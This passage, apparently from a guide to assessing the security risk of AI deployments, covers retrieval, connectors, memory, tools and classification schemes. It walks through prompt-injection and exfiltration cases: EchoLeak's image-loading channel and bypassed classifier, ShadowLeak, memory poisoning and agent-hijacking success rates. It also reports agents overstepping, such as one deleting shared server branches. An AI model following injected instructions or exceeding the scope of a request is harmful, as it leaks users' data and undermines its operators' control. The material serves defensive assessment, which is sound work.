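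Enforcing permissions inside the database seems to work well when the permissions are right, because the database never returns forbidden rows, whatever the model does. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval, cites an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which enforcing permissions this way cut leakage between customers' data from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, which is weak evidence by itself.

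The same survey reports that some defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents are wrongly labelled. Filters that infer confidentiality from the wording of a query do worse than fixed rules. In one case, a filter caught only 74% of what it should have when users did not name the project they were asking about.

A retriever that enforces permissions correctly can also expose old mistakes in them. Suppose somebody shared the redundancy plan with the whole company in 2019 and nobody noticed, because nobody knew where to look. A retriever will find it for the first employee who asks about job cuts, and the permission check will pass. An organisation that adds retrieval to a large file store should expect to spend time cleaning up permissions, which may well take longer than testing the assistant.

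### Documents and refusals

Adding documents can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, much as adding tools did in the experiments with web agents. An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from about 20 million on Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each reply was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe replies with documents. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

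Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase. In 94.7% of cases, the retrieved set contained no document that both of the researchers' automatic judges rated harmful, yet Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe replies in 7.9% of those cases. In one example, a model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers to follow vehicles into advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model added harmful details from its training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The effect varied a lot between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% without documents to only 0.7% with safe ones.

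A later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), gives a narrower picture. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so search quality could not affect the result. They asked five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model gave harmful responses most often when the documents included the answer and least often when they were random. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. The rate rose slightly for Phi-4 and clearly for Qwen 2.5 7B.

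Extra text alone therefore does not seem to weaken refusals, while related text weakens them in some models but not others. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different definitions of safe. The passage about GPS trackers is harmless in itself, so An and colleagues' judges could rate it safe, but it gave the user something close to an answer.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to current commercial models, because the first study's models are old and the second study excluded commercial models to avoid breaking the vendors' terms of service with its questions. The studies do show that a refusal test has to run with retrieval switched on. A test without retrieval can overstate or understate the risk, since An and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts tuned on a model without documents mostly failed once documents were present. How much this matters depends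 on who uses the deployment and what it searches. It is a minor concern for the furniture shop's internal assistant and a larger one for a public assistant that searches a chemical supplier's technical library.

### Whose access a connector uses

Some developers give a connector a service account, which has the same rights no matter who is asking. If that account can open every customer's record, even a new employee can open them all through the assistant, unless other software checks the employee's permissions. Developers can instead use delegated access, where the connector acts for a particular user and can reach only what that user can.

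Delegated access usually runs on OAuth, a standard that lets one application use an account at another without learning the password. The user approves a list of permissions, called the scope, on a consent screen. According to Agarwal's *What the Vercel Context AI incident means for you*, Google then issues the application an access token and a refresh token, which the application stores on its own servers and uses on the user's behalf. The access token is short-lived, but the application can use the refresh token to get new ones without the user present. Someone who steals a usable token generally doesn't need the user's password or the code from their phone.

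With delegated access, a connector can access only what both the scope and the user's own rights allow. A token for reading files gives access to far more if it belongs to the finance director than to a trainee. The entry "Google Drive, read-only" in a capability profile is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't identify whose Drive it is.

A read-only connector can also leak data. It cannot change anything in the connected service, but read-only access does not limit where the text goes after the model has read it. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes, researchers emailed hidden instructions to a user who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could also browse the web. The agent looked up private data in the inbox and sent it out by visiting a web address that contained it,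 so it needed no permission to send mail. The request came from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of real victims.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows how hard the outward channel can be to spot. It is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security devised the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*.

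An outsider with no account at the company could inject instructions into Copilot by emailing an employee, because Copilot could later retrieve that email while answering the employee's question about something else. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers worded their instructions as an ordinary business request to the human reader, and the classifier missed them.

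Copilot was designed to read the employee's other emails and every file the employee could open, so the hostile email put all of that data within the attacker's reach.

The data left through the chat window. Copilot could not send email by itself, but its answers could contain links and images, and the chat window loaded images automatically. Loading an image means requesting a web address, and that address can contain other text, such as a line from a confidential file. Microsoft had two defences. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The employee therefore only had to ask a normal question for the data to leave, and did not have to click anything.

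Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, so customers had to do nothing. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which slightly overstates the case, since researchers carried it out and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

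An assessor who relied on a capability profile listing "reads mail, reads files, cannot send" would have missed the attack, even though the profile described Copilot's tools accurately. Applying Willison's lethal trifecta would have revealed the risk, but only if the assessor counted loading an image as communication.

Microsoft's fixes closed particular routes but left the combination of capabilities in place. In December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, by then working at Cato AI Labs, published three similar vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, one used images that Bing fetched, another used links inside documents that Copilot generated and Microsoft's background software then opened, and the third escaped the closed environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched all three between September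 and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such flaws. Still, an assessor who had marked EchoLeak as fixed in 2025 would have been wrong to treat the outward channel as closed.

### A stolen token at a supplier

EchoLeak required the model to follow a stranger's instructions, but a connector can do damage even if the model works as intended. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, found this in April 2026.

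The supplier in this case was Context.ai, which in June 2025 had released an office suite with AI agents that could act in a user's other applications. According to the company's own *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" on the consent screen. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but its Google Workspace settings apparently let an employee grant that much access.

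In March 2026, an intruder broke into Context.ai's cloud servers and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. The intruder appears to have used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the attacker then took over an employee's account, got into some of Vercel's internal systems and read settings that Vercel had not marked as sensitive. The attacker also compromised the Vercel credentials of what Vercel called a limited subset of customers. The theft at Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. Vercel (2026) declared the incident closed on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

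Neither company's account mentions prompt injection. The attacker could use the token without fooling a model, so a better model would have made no difference. A similar breach happened two months later at Klue, a supplier of market intelligence. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes how attackers got in through a long-dormant credential, collected the tokens that Klue's customers used to connect other services, and took data from those customers' sales systems.

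Vercel's case is a problem for any classification scheme, because a scheme can only classify deployments that somebody has listed. It also shows that the scope on the consent screen determines much of L, since a token that could read only one calendar would have been far less useful to the intruder.

### What the assessor should ask

When a deployment has retrieval, the assessor needs answers to these questions:

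- Who can add or edit text in each source, including through web forms, imports and email?
- Does the software check the asker's permissions before a passage reaches the model, and how soon does it notice when those permissions change?
- Can the owner find out which passages produced a given reply, and remove a bad one quickly?
- Does the model still refuse what it should when retrieval is on?

Two simple tests cover much of this risk. The assessor can plant a harmless false passage and see whether the deployment repeats it. The assessor can also put a distinctive phrase in a restricted file and ask the deployment for it from an account without access to that file.

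A connector calls for different questions:

- Whose account does it use, what scope does the token carry, and what can that account actually open?
- Would a narrower scope do the job?
- Where does the supplier store the token, when does it expire, and who can revoke it?
- By what routes can text leave, including images, links, generated files and requests from the vendor's own servers?

The answers can go out of date, partly because a connector's tools may change after approval. To test the last answer, the assessor can send the deployment an email that asks it to load an address the assessor controls, then check whether that address receives a request.

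Without retrieval, the assessor can skip document permissions and poisoned stores, and the vendor's ordinary refusal results are more informative. Without connectors, the assessor has no tokens to trace or scopes to review. If the deployment has neither, its input is mostly what the developer and the user wrote, but users also paste and upload material, as the recruiter did with the CVs, so the assessor should still ask what they bring in. The owner's word that there are no connectors is weak evidence. A better source is the list of applications that employees have authorised, which a Google Workspace administrator can look up. At Vercel, an administrator could have found the grant to Context.ai there months before the theft.

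## What do persistent memory and the power to act add to the risk?

The furniture shop can delete a hostile email to stop it from misleading the assistant. If the assistant has persistent memory, though, it may already have saved a note based on the email. An employee who notices a wrong answer can ignore it, but if the assistant has the power to act and wrongly pays a refund, somebody has to get the money back.

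### Writing and recalling a memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe persistent memory with two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the store of memories, U is the model's input in the current session, including any attached document, and W is whatever decides what to save. In a later session with a new input U′, R picks memories from the enlarged store M′, and the model G uses them to write its reply y.

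R does much the same job as the retriever that searches the shop's policy folder, but R searches memory that the deployment itself writes. The shop can control edits to the folder more easily than it can control what enters memory, because anyone whose text reaches the assistant may influence what it saves.

In some products, the model saves a memory by calling a tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and extracts what seems worth keeping, so a check on the live conversation may not catch a bad memory entry. Some products then put every stored memory into the model's input, while others include only the few that best match the request.

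The rough formula N × q × L counts a hostile text once if it reaches the model once. With persistent memory, the same text can do harm in every later session that touches its subject, so L has to cover all of those sessions.

A memory that several people share also passes information between them, even without an attacker. If one employee mentions a customer's debts, the assistant might bring them up with a colleague who has no right to know. Checking file permissions prevents this only if the software copies a document's permissions to any note it makes from it.

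### Experiments with false memories

In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, the attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, and never touches the memory store. One language model drafted a reusable passage meant to make the assistant save a false memory, and another criticised the failures until the passage worked well. The researchers then tested 700 combinations of document and false memory. In 500, the false memory concerned the assistant's behaviour or the user's preferences and beliefs. In the other 200, it concerned an action, such as uploading every exported file to an outside address.

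| Model | Saved false memories about behaviour | Saved false memories about actions | Followed a recalled memory in a related agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The rates in the two middle columns apply when the model saves memories itself. They were lower when a separate program did the saving, falling from 91.5% to 46.5% for GPT-5.5's memories about actions. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a rival product's document format and memory tool, so the rate depends partly on the deployment.

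In the later session, the document was gone and the false memory was stored among genuine ones. The software retrieved it for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated tasks.

The last column of the table covers only memories that the software had already stored and recalled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them but had saved so few that the whole attack would rarely work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also measures later influence only for false entries that reached the store, so the overall chance of influence is that rate multiplied by the chance of storage.

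Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks that had already worked on public websites, and 24 of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. The weakness therefore exists in real products, but 24 in 25 is not a general success rate, because the researchers used only attacks that had already succeeded.

When users share an agent's memory, one user can corrupt the answers another gets. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on agents that save past questions with their reasoning and reuse them as examples. The attacker, an ordinary user, asks a medical agent about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent answers from B's record and saves its reasoning. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter additions, until the memory holds an ordinary-looking question about A with reasoning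 that leads to B's record. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent retrieves that example and may copy its reasoning, answering from B's record.

Across three kinds of agent, the attacker got the false records stored 98.2% of the time, and the agent followed them 76.8% of the time. Both figures are for agents whose users all share one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

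The success rates of memory poisoning also depend on how much genuine material the memory holds. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a medical-records agent. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine records stored, two of them about the victim, success fell to about 7% and 0%. It rose to 38% and 27% when the attacker planted more records and the agent retrieved ten at a time instead of three.

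This reply weakens the original result but is not conclusive. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and one question, and their agent chose records by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. The false records mentioned a second patient, which made them less similar to the clinician's question, so the agent retrieved genuine records instead. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, the attacker could reword a false memory to resemble likely requests, and the software then recalled it even among genuine memories. Having many genuine records in memory therefore gives some protection against a crude false entry, but probably little against one worded to match likely requests.

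Defences that rely on a model's judgement gave uneven results. Sunil and colleagues had the agent's own model help score each new record for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 records, 54 of them malicious, and gave every one the top score. Pulipaka and colleagues refined a written warning until Kimi K2.6 saved only 6.2% of the false memories about behaviour, but an attack adapted to the warning raised that to 64.6%.

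A limit outside the model looks more dependable. The shop could turn off saving to memory whenever the input contains a customer's text. This extends the rule that a model's rights should drop to those of whoever wrote its input. The shop could also keep a separate memory for each employee and record the source of every entry, so that someone can find and delete anything saved from a hostile email. The assessor needs at least two sessions to test these limits. In the first, the assistant reads a document containing a harmless false instruction about the user. In the second, the assessor asks a related question without the document and checks whether the instruction is still in memory.

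### Sorting actions

"Can take actions" is too broad an entry for a capability profile, because it covers both adding a label to an order and emptying the shop's bank account. Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, proposes that every tool declare two properties when a developer registers it. One is whether somebody can undo its effects. The other is whether repeating the same call adds to those effects. Engineers call a tool "idempotent" if repeats add nothing. Setting a status field and adding a deletable comment are Shen's examples, and the shop supplies the other two:

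| | Repeating adds nothing | Repeating adds to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can undo it | Archiving an email | Adding a comment that someone can delete |
| Nobody can undo it | Setting a status field | Paying a refund |

Changing a status field can be irreversible even though a person can usually set the field back. If changing an order to "dispatched" sends out a van, resetting the field does not recall the van. The declaration therefore has to describe the tool as connected in this deployment, and Shen warns that nobody can infer it from a tool's name or description.

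Shen proposes, but has not tested, choosing safeguards by whether an action can be reversed and whether its effects add up when it is repeated. An irreversible action whose effects add up would require firm confirmation beforehand. An irreversible action whose effects do not add up would need confirmation once, and the software could retry it only with a record identifying the original call. For reversible actions, the software would have to keep a way to undo them. The same two properties give an assessor a quick way to find dangerous tools. For example, a refund agent that loses its connection halfway through a payment and tries again could pay twice, even without an attack.

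Shen's scheme omits reach, meaning how many records, people or systems one call can affect and whether any are outside the organisation. Its table puts emailing one customer in the same cell as emailing all 40,000. The assessor should also record which actions need a person's approval before they run.

Some of this information may already exist. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post describes four labels that a tool's supplier can set: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. If a tool is unlabelled, the standard's default is the riskiest value for all four. A tool labelled non-destructive can still make irreversible changes, because the standard uses "destructive" to mean the opposite of "additive". For example, a supplier could truthfully label an email tool non-destructive because sending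 a message deletes nothing, even though nobody can reliably recall the message.

The labels are hints. Many suppliers leave them out, and a dishonest supplier can mark a tool read-only when it deletes files. The project recommends network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment for running software) wherever an organisation needs a guarantee. An assessor could draft the profile from the labels, then check the important ones by running the tools on a test account.

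### Code execution

A tool that runs code has no fixed place in Shen's table because it can read a file, call a web service, email a stranger or wipe a database, depending on what the model writes. The profile should therefore list everything the code could reach from the machine it runs on and the account it runs under, including stored passwords and the network.

Code execution can also give an attack the one capability it lacks. The Model Context Protocol project cites a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar event. The agent had a calendar connector and a tool for running code on the user's computer. The connector brought in the hostile text, but the code tool made the attack dangerous. That would be true whether the tool was connected through the protocol or built into the agent.

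Users' approval settings can let an agent run much more code than its documentation suggests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before each command, but users can permanently approve a type of command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every command by June 2026. Another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. An assessor who assumed from the documentation that Claude Code asks for approval would therefore be wrong about almost half of these users.

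A sandbox with no network access and only copies of files greatly reduces the danger. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability needs configuring, and that any task requiring the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Noting in a profile that a deployment runs in a sandbox is therefore useful only if the profile also states what the sandbox lets through.

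### How easily attackers can hijack an agent

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested how often an AI agent follows instructions hidden in its data. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes the tests. The agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then had one of the best records of resisting such attacks. It received ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank, and the data for those tasks contained an attacker's instructions.

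The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the deployment.

CAISI then looked at five malicious tasks separately. Downloading and running a hostile script had a high success rate and severe consequences, because a script can start many further attacks. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across the five tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the attacks for some tasks must have failed nearly every time. The shop therefore can't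 learn much about its refund tool from an average, and the tool needs its own repeated test.

Newer models do better, but attackers in a public contest succeeded at least once against all 13 leading models tested, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The security firm Gray Swan organised the contest and published the results with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 contestants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in its final reply to the user, so an employee who reads only that reply could miss such an attack.

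Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was rare.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, made 720 attempts against current Claude models in Claude Code with its automatic action checks on. None succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review on and 19.03% with full access. These are good results for Claude, but the testers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI's figure rose from 11% to 81% once attacks were written for the model under test. An organisation with a valuable target should expect attackers to tailor their attacks to its model.

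### Damage without an attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents among its own staff. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, which can be stored on one programmer's computer or on a shared server. The agent deleted the branches on the server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

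The agent had permission to delete branches, and its interpretation of the request was a possible one. Limiting the tool to local branches or keeping a recoverable copy on the server would have helped, but better detection of hostile text would not have. Anthropic attributes other incidents in the log, including an attempt to restructure a live database, to the same overeagerness.

An agent with powerful tools needs testing even if no outsider can send it text. An internal agent that reads only its shop's stock list might misread "clear the old sofas" and delete the product records. Assessors can test for this kind of failure by giving the agent vague requests and ambiguous names.

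### Agents that instruct other agents

Suppose the shop splits its assistant into two agents for safety, one that reads the mailbox but cannot make payments and another that pays refunds but doesn't read email. If the mail agent can send requests to the refund agent, a stranger's instruction hidden in an email can still cause a payment, because the refund agent receives it as an internal request.

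In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a subagent (an agent that another agent starts) receives its instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the request when one agent hands it to another, while it is still clear that an agent and not the user chose the task. It checks again when the work comes back, because the subagent may have read hostile content while working. If the second check finds a problem, the system adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

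Memory can make delegation riskier. In *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents without defences, false memories moved 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. False memories from another agent or a tool's output did more damage than those from a user's input.

There is still little evidence about groups of agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined 22 with public code or data more closely. Most of the experiments involved a single agent, and few covered complex groups or long-running attacks. Until there is more evidence, a cautious assessor would include in each agent's profile the capabilities of every agent it can instruct. The shop's mail agent would then count as able to pay refunds, unless software between it and the agent that pays them checks each request against a real order and a real employee.

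### Granting permissions task by task

A furniture shop's agent might need the refund tool for one request in twenty, but it usually has access to it all day. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could grant permissions separately for each task. The experiment used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments, each task labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan weighted the permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure score of 31.

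On 100 test tasks, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of that exposure. Noyan then added a small language model that read each task's description and granted only the permissions it classed as necessary, which raised the reduction to 84.4%. Both figures are measured against an agent with all 15 permissions, which few organisations would grant, so they make the controls look more effective than they would be in practice. Compared with departmental limits, which are a fairer baseline, task-by-task granting removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

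The drawback was that 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had set a limit of fewer than 10 before starting, and no version met it. The experiment didn't include a working agent or any attacks, so it measured how much an attacker could misuse, not how often an attack would succeed. An attacker who can alter the task description may be able to make the small model grant more permissions.

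Noyan also tried banning dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. When permissions were granted task by task, the bans removed nothing further. When the bans applied to a department's whole list of permissions, they blocked up to 31% of one department's legitimate tasks, although 56 of the 57 blocked tasks never needed both permissions in the banned pair. This somewhat supports applying combination rules to what an agent uses in a session, as Meta's Rule of Two does, rather than to everything it might hold.

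The shop could get part of this benefit without a classifier. Its software could make the refund tool available only after an employee opens a refund request, and only for that order.

### Human approval

Most of these schemes require a person to approve each of the riskiest actions. This protection depends on the person's attention, which Anthropic's data suggest fades quickly. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, although this figure alone does not prove carelessness because most of the requests are probably harmless.

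In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

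Anthropic was promoting the automatic check. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and people with more to lose might do better. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, mostly because it treated something the user had said as broader consent than the user meant. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

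People seem to pay more attention when the question is bigger and comes less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The shop would do better to let reversible actions run without approval and require it only for refunds and mass emails, with the amount and the recipient shown on the screen. An assessor should not count approval as a safeguard just because there is an approval button. They can test it by adding an obviously wrong refund, which the software will not really pay, to an ordinary afternoon's requests and seeing whether anyone stops it.

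## How do existing schemes sort AI deployments?

After looking at a deployment's sources, connectors, memory and tools, an assessor has to decide which class it belongs to. Several companies and public bodies have published schemes for this. Some are ladders, which rank deployments, usually from less to more autonomous. Others are sets of types, which group deployments by architecture or by who built them. A few are profiles, which record several attributes separately. The choice matters because the same assistant can rank near the bottom of one ladder and at the top of another.

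### Ladders

NVIDIA, best known for its chips, grades how freely the model can choose what happens next. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* has four levels:

| Level | What happens after a request | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software calls one model once | Ordinary security for a programming interface |
| 1 | The software makes several calls in a fixed order | Trace the data by hand and order the steps so that untrusted text never reaches a sensitive tool |
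| 2 | The model picks between branches at fixed points | List every path, isolate or clean untrusted text, and consider human approval |
| 3 | The model freely chooses its tools and steps, and when to stop | Clean and track untrusted text, and consider human approval |

The levels measure how hard it is to trace untrusted text through the system. A level 2 deployment with two decision points and three branches at each has at most nine paths, so an assessor can examine them all. A level 3 agent that picks one of five tools at each step could follow any of 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) sequences in ten steps, and it may run for longer.

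Since nobody can check that many paths, NVIDIA recommends taint tracing for level 3 where possible. The software marks a run once untrusted text has entered it, then blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to authorise them again. The furniture shop could do a simple version of this by withdrawing the refund tool whenever the input includes a customer's email. But an agent feeds its results back into later steps, so the mark can spread to everything it does afterwards.

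NVIDIA concluded from its experience securing such systems that most of the risk lies in their tools, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a higher risk. A level 3 agent can be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and something checks its output before use. A level 1 system can be fairly safe with a sensitive tool if untrusted text cannot reach that tool.

According to NVIDIA, the main danger in a system without sensitive tools is misinformation. That is true only if "tool" includes display features such as the chat window in the EchoLeak attack, and NVIDIA does list data theft through such features as a threat. NVIDIA also recommends classifying each tool by what it can do but provides no scale for this, so its four levels cover only part of the classification it recommends.

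Amazon's cloud business combines two measures in one ladder. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* defines "agency" as the range of actions a system may take and "autonomy" as how far it decides and acts without a person. It illustrates its four scopes with an assistant that arranges meetings:

- In Scope 1 (no agency), a person asks for free times. The assistant follows fixed steps to find them, and the person books the meeting.
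- In Scope 2 (prescribed agency), the assistant also offers to send the invitation, and sends it once the person approves.
- In Scope 3 (supervised agency), the person asks for a meeting and the assistant books the best time without checking back.
- In Scope 4 (full agency), nobody asks. The assistant reads the summary of an earlier meeting, finds that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a time.

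AWS suggests controls for each scope under six headings, including identity, logging and memory protection. The logging controls range from recording local activity in Scope 1 to continuously analysing the agent's behaviour in Scope 4.

AWS points out that a system can have high agency and low autonomy, but its scopes raise the two together. An agent that can change every system in a company, with a person's approval each time, fits no scope exactly. Scope 2 includes the approval, but AWS describes its agency as limited. Persistent memory is similarly hard to place, because AWS lists it as a feature of Scope 3, while a Scope 1 system keeps information only for the current workflow. A read-only assistant with memory between sessions fits neither description, even though one hostile email could mislead it for months.

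The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) uses a simpler scale. A level 1 agent observes. It reads defined sources and shows its output only to the person who asked. A level 2 agent advises, for example by drafting an email or writing code, and a person carries out any action. A level 3 agent acts only after a person approves each action. A level 4 agent acts by itself within set limits, and people review exceptions and logs.

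Each of Gartner's levels adds security requirements. Level 1 needs access limits, logging and basic security tests. Level 2 adds accuracy tests and training for users, who may trust a wrong answer. Level 3 needs strong security testing, an audit trail of approvals and a plan for incidents involving the agent. Level 4 adds continuous monitoring, fast rollback and an automatic stop when the agent crosses a threshold. Gartner argues that uniform rules fail because strict ones drive employees to build simple agents in secret, while loose ones leave autonomous agents unprotected. It predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents by 2027 after production incidents expose gaps in governance. Gartner gives no data to support this forecast, but its argument against uniform rules doesn't depend on it.

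These ladders treat human approval differently. The shop's refund agent is at NVIDIA's level 3 whether or not an employee approves each refund, because NVIDIA counts approval as a safeguard. If the shop removes the approval step, the agent moves from Gartner's level 3 to level 4 and from AWS's Scope 2 to Scope 3. Approval often fails, as Anthropic's experiment showed, and Gartner warns that tired or hurried reviewers can create a false sense of safety. An assessor who uses Gartner's or AWS's ladder should therefore test the approval step before assigning the lower class.

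A ladder mostly leaves out data. Gartner blames many failures on organisations that confuse an agent's ability to act with the access it has, yet its levels grade only the ability to act. A level 1 assistant may read the furniture shop's stock list or a hospital's patient records. Gartner recommends light controls at this level because the risk is mainly data exposure and inaccurate output, but data exposure at the hospital could be a severe incident.

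### Types

Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* sorts deployments by architecture, covering chatbots, retrieval applications and agents, with typical threats and defences for each. Threats to chatbots include hostile user input and attempts to extract the system prompt. Retrieval applications also face instructions hidden in documents, and agents also face tool misuse and untrustworthy tool results. This sorting helps when choosing tests, because each type comes with a list of threats to test for.

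The types are less useful for deciding how much testing to do. Cisco's examples of agents are research assistants, coding assistants and penetration-testing assistants. A research assistant may only read web pages, while a penetration-testing assistant breaks into computers. Cisco's chatbots also vary, with some remembering past conversations and one tracking users' financial transactions. Two deployments of the same type can therefore have very different permissions, which the type doesn't show.

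Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, sorts mainly by who built the deployment and where it runs. It has five archetypes, or recurring kinds of deployment:

- assistants embedded in software the organisation buys, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot
- agents that business staff build on low-code platforms
- systems that the organisation's own engineers build
- coding agents and personal tools that run on employees' devices
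- models that the organisation trains or adapts itself.

Zenity's archetypes share some risks, although the company argues that they don't and that security controls therefore do not transfer between them. It lists prompt injection as a risk for embedded assistants, low-code agents and systems built by engineers, and it warns about Model Context Protocol connections for both engineers' systems and device-based tools. Zenity sells protection for all five archetypes, so it has a reason to stress their differences. The archetypes are still useful for finding deployments because different people know about each type. For example, the IT department will know about Copilot but may not know what the sales team recently built.

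The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, combines types with a measure of how well the organisation can govern them. Its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model is part of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, which came out in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine lists six adoption types from the launch:

| Type | What it covers |
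|---|---|
| AT0 | "Shadow AI", which employees use without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that its vendor fully controls |
| AT2 | A vendor's AI platform that works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up without programming and that acts on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code with privileges on a computer or in the cloud |
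| AT5 | An agent that the organisation built, and whose identity, tools and limits it controls |

The other side of the grid has four governance levels. At level 0, the organisation has no policy for agents and keeps few logs. At level 1, it runs pilots without defined limits. At level 2, it has formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, but checks the agents only periodically. At level 3, it monitors them continuously and can stop them immediately.

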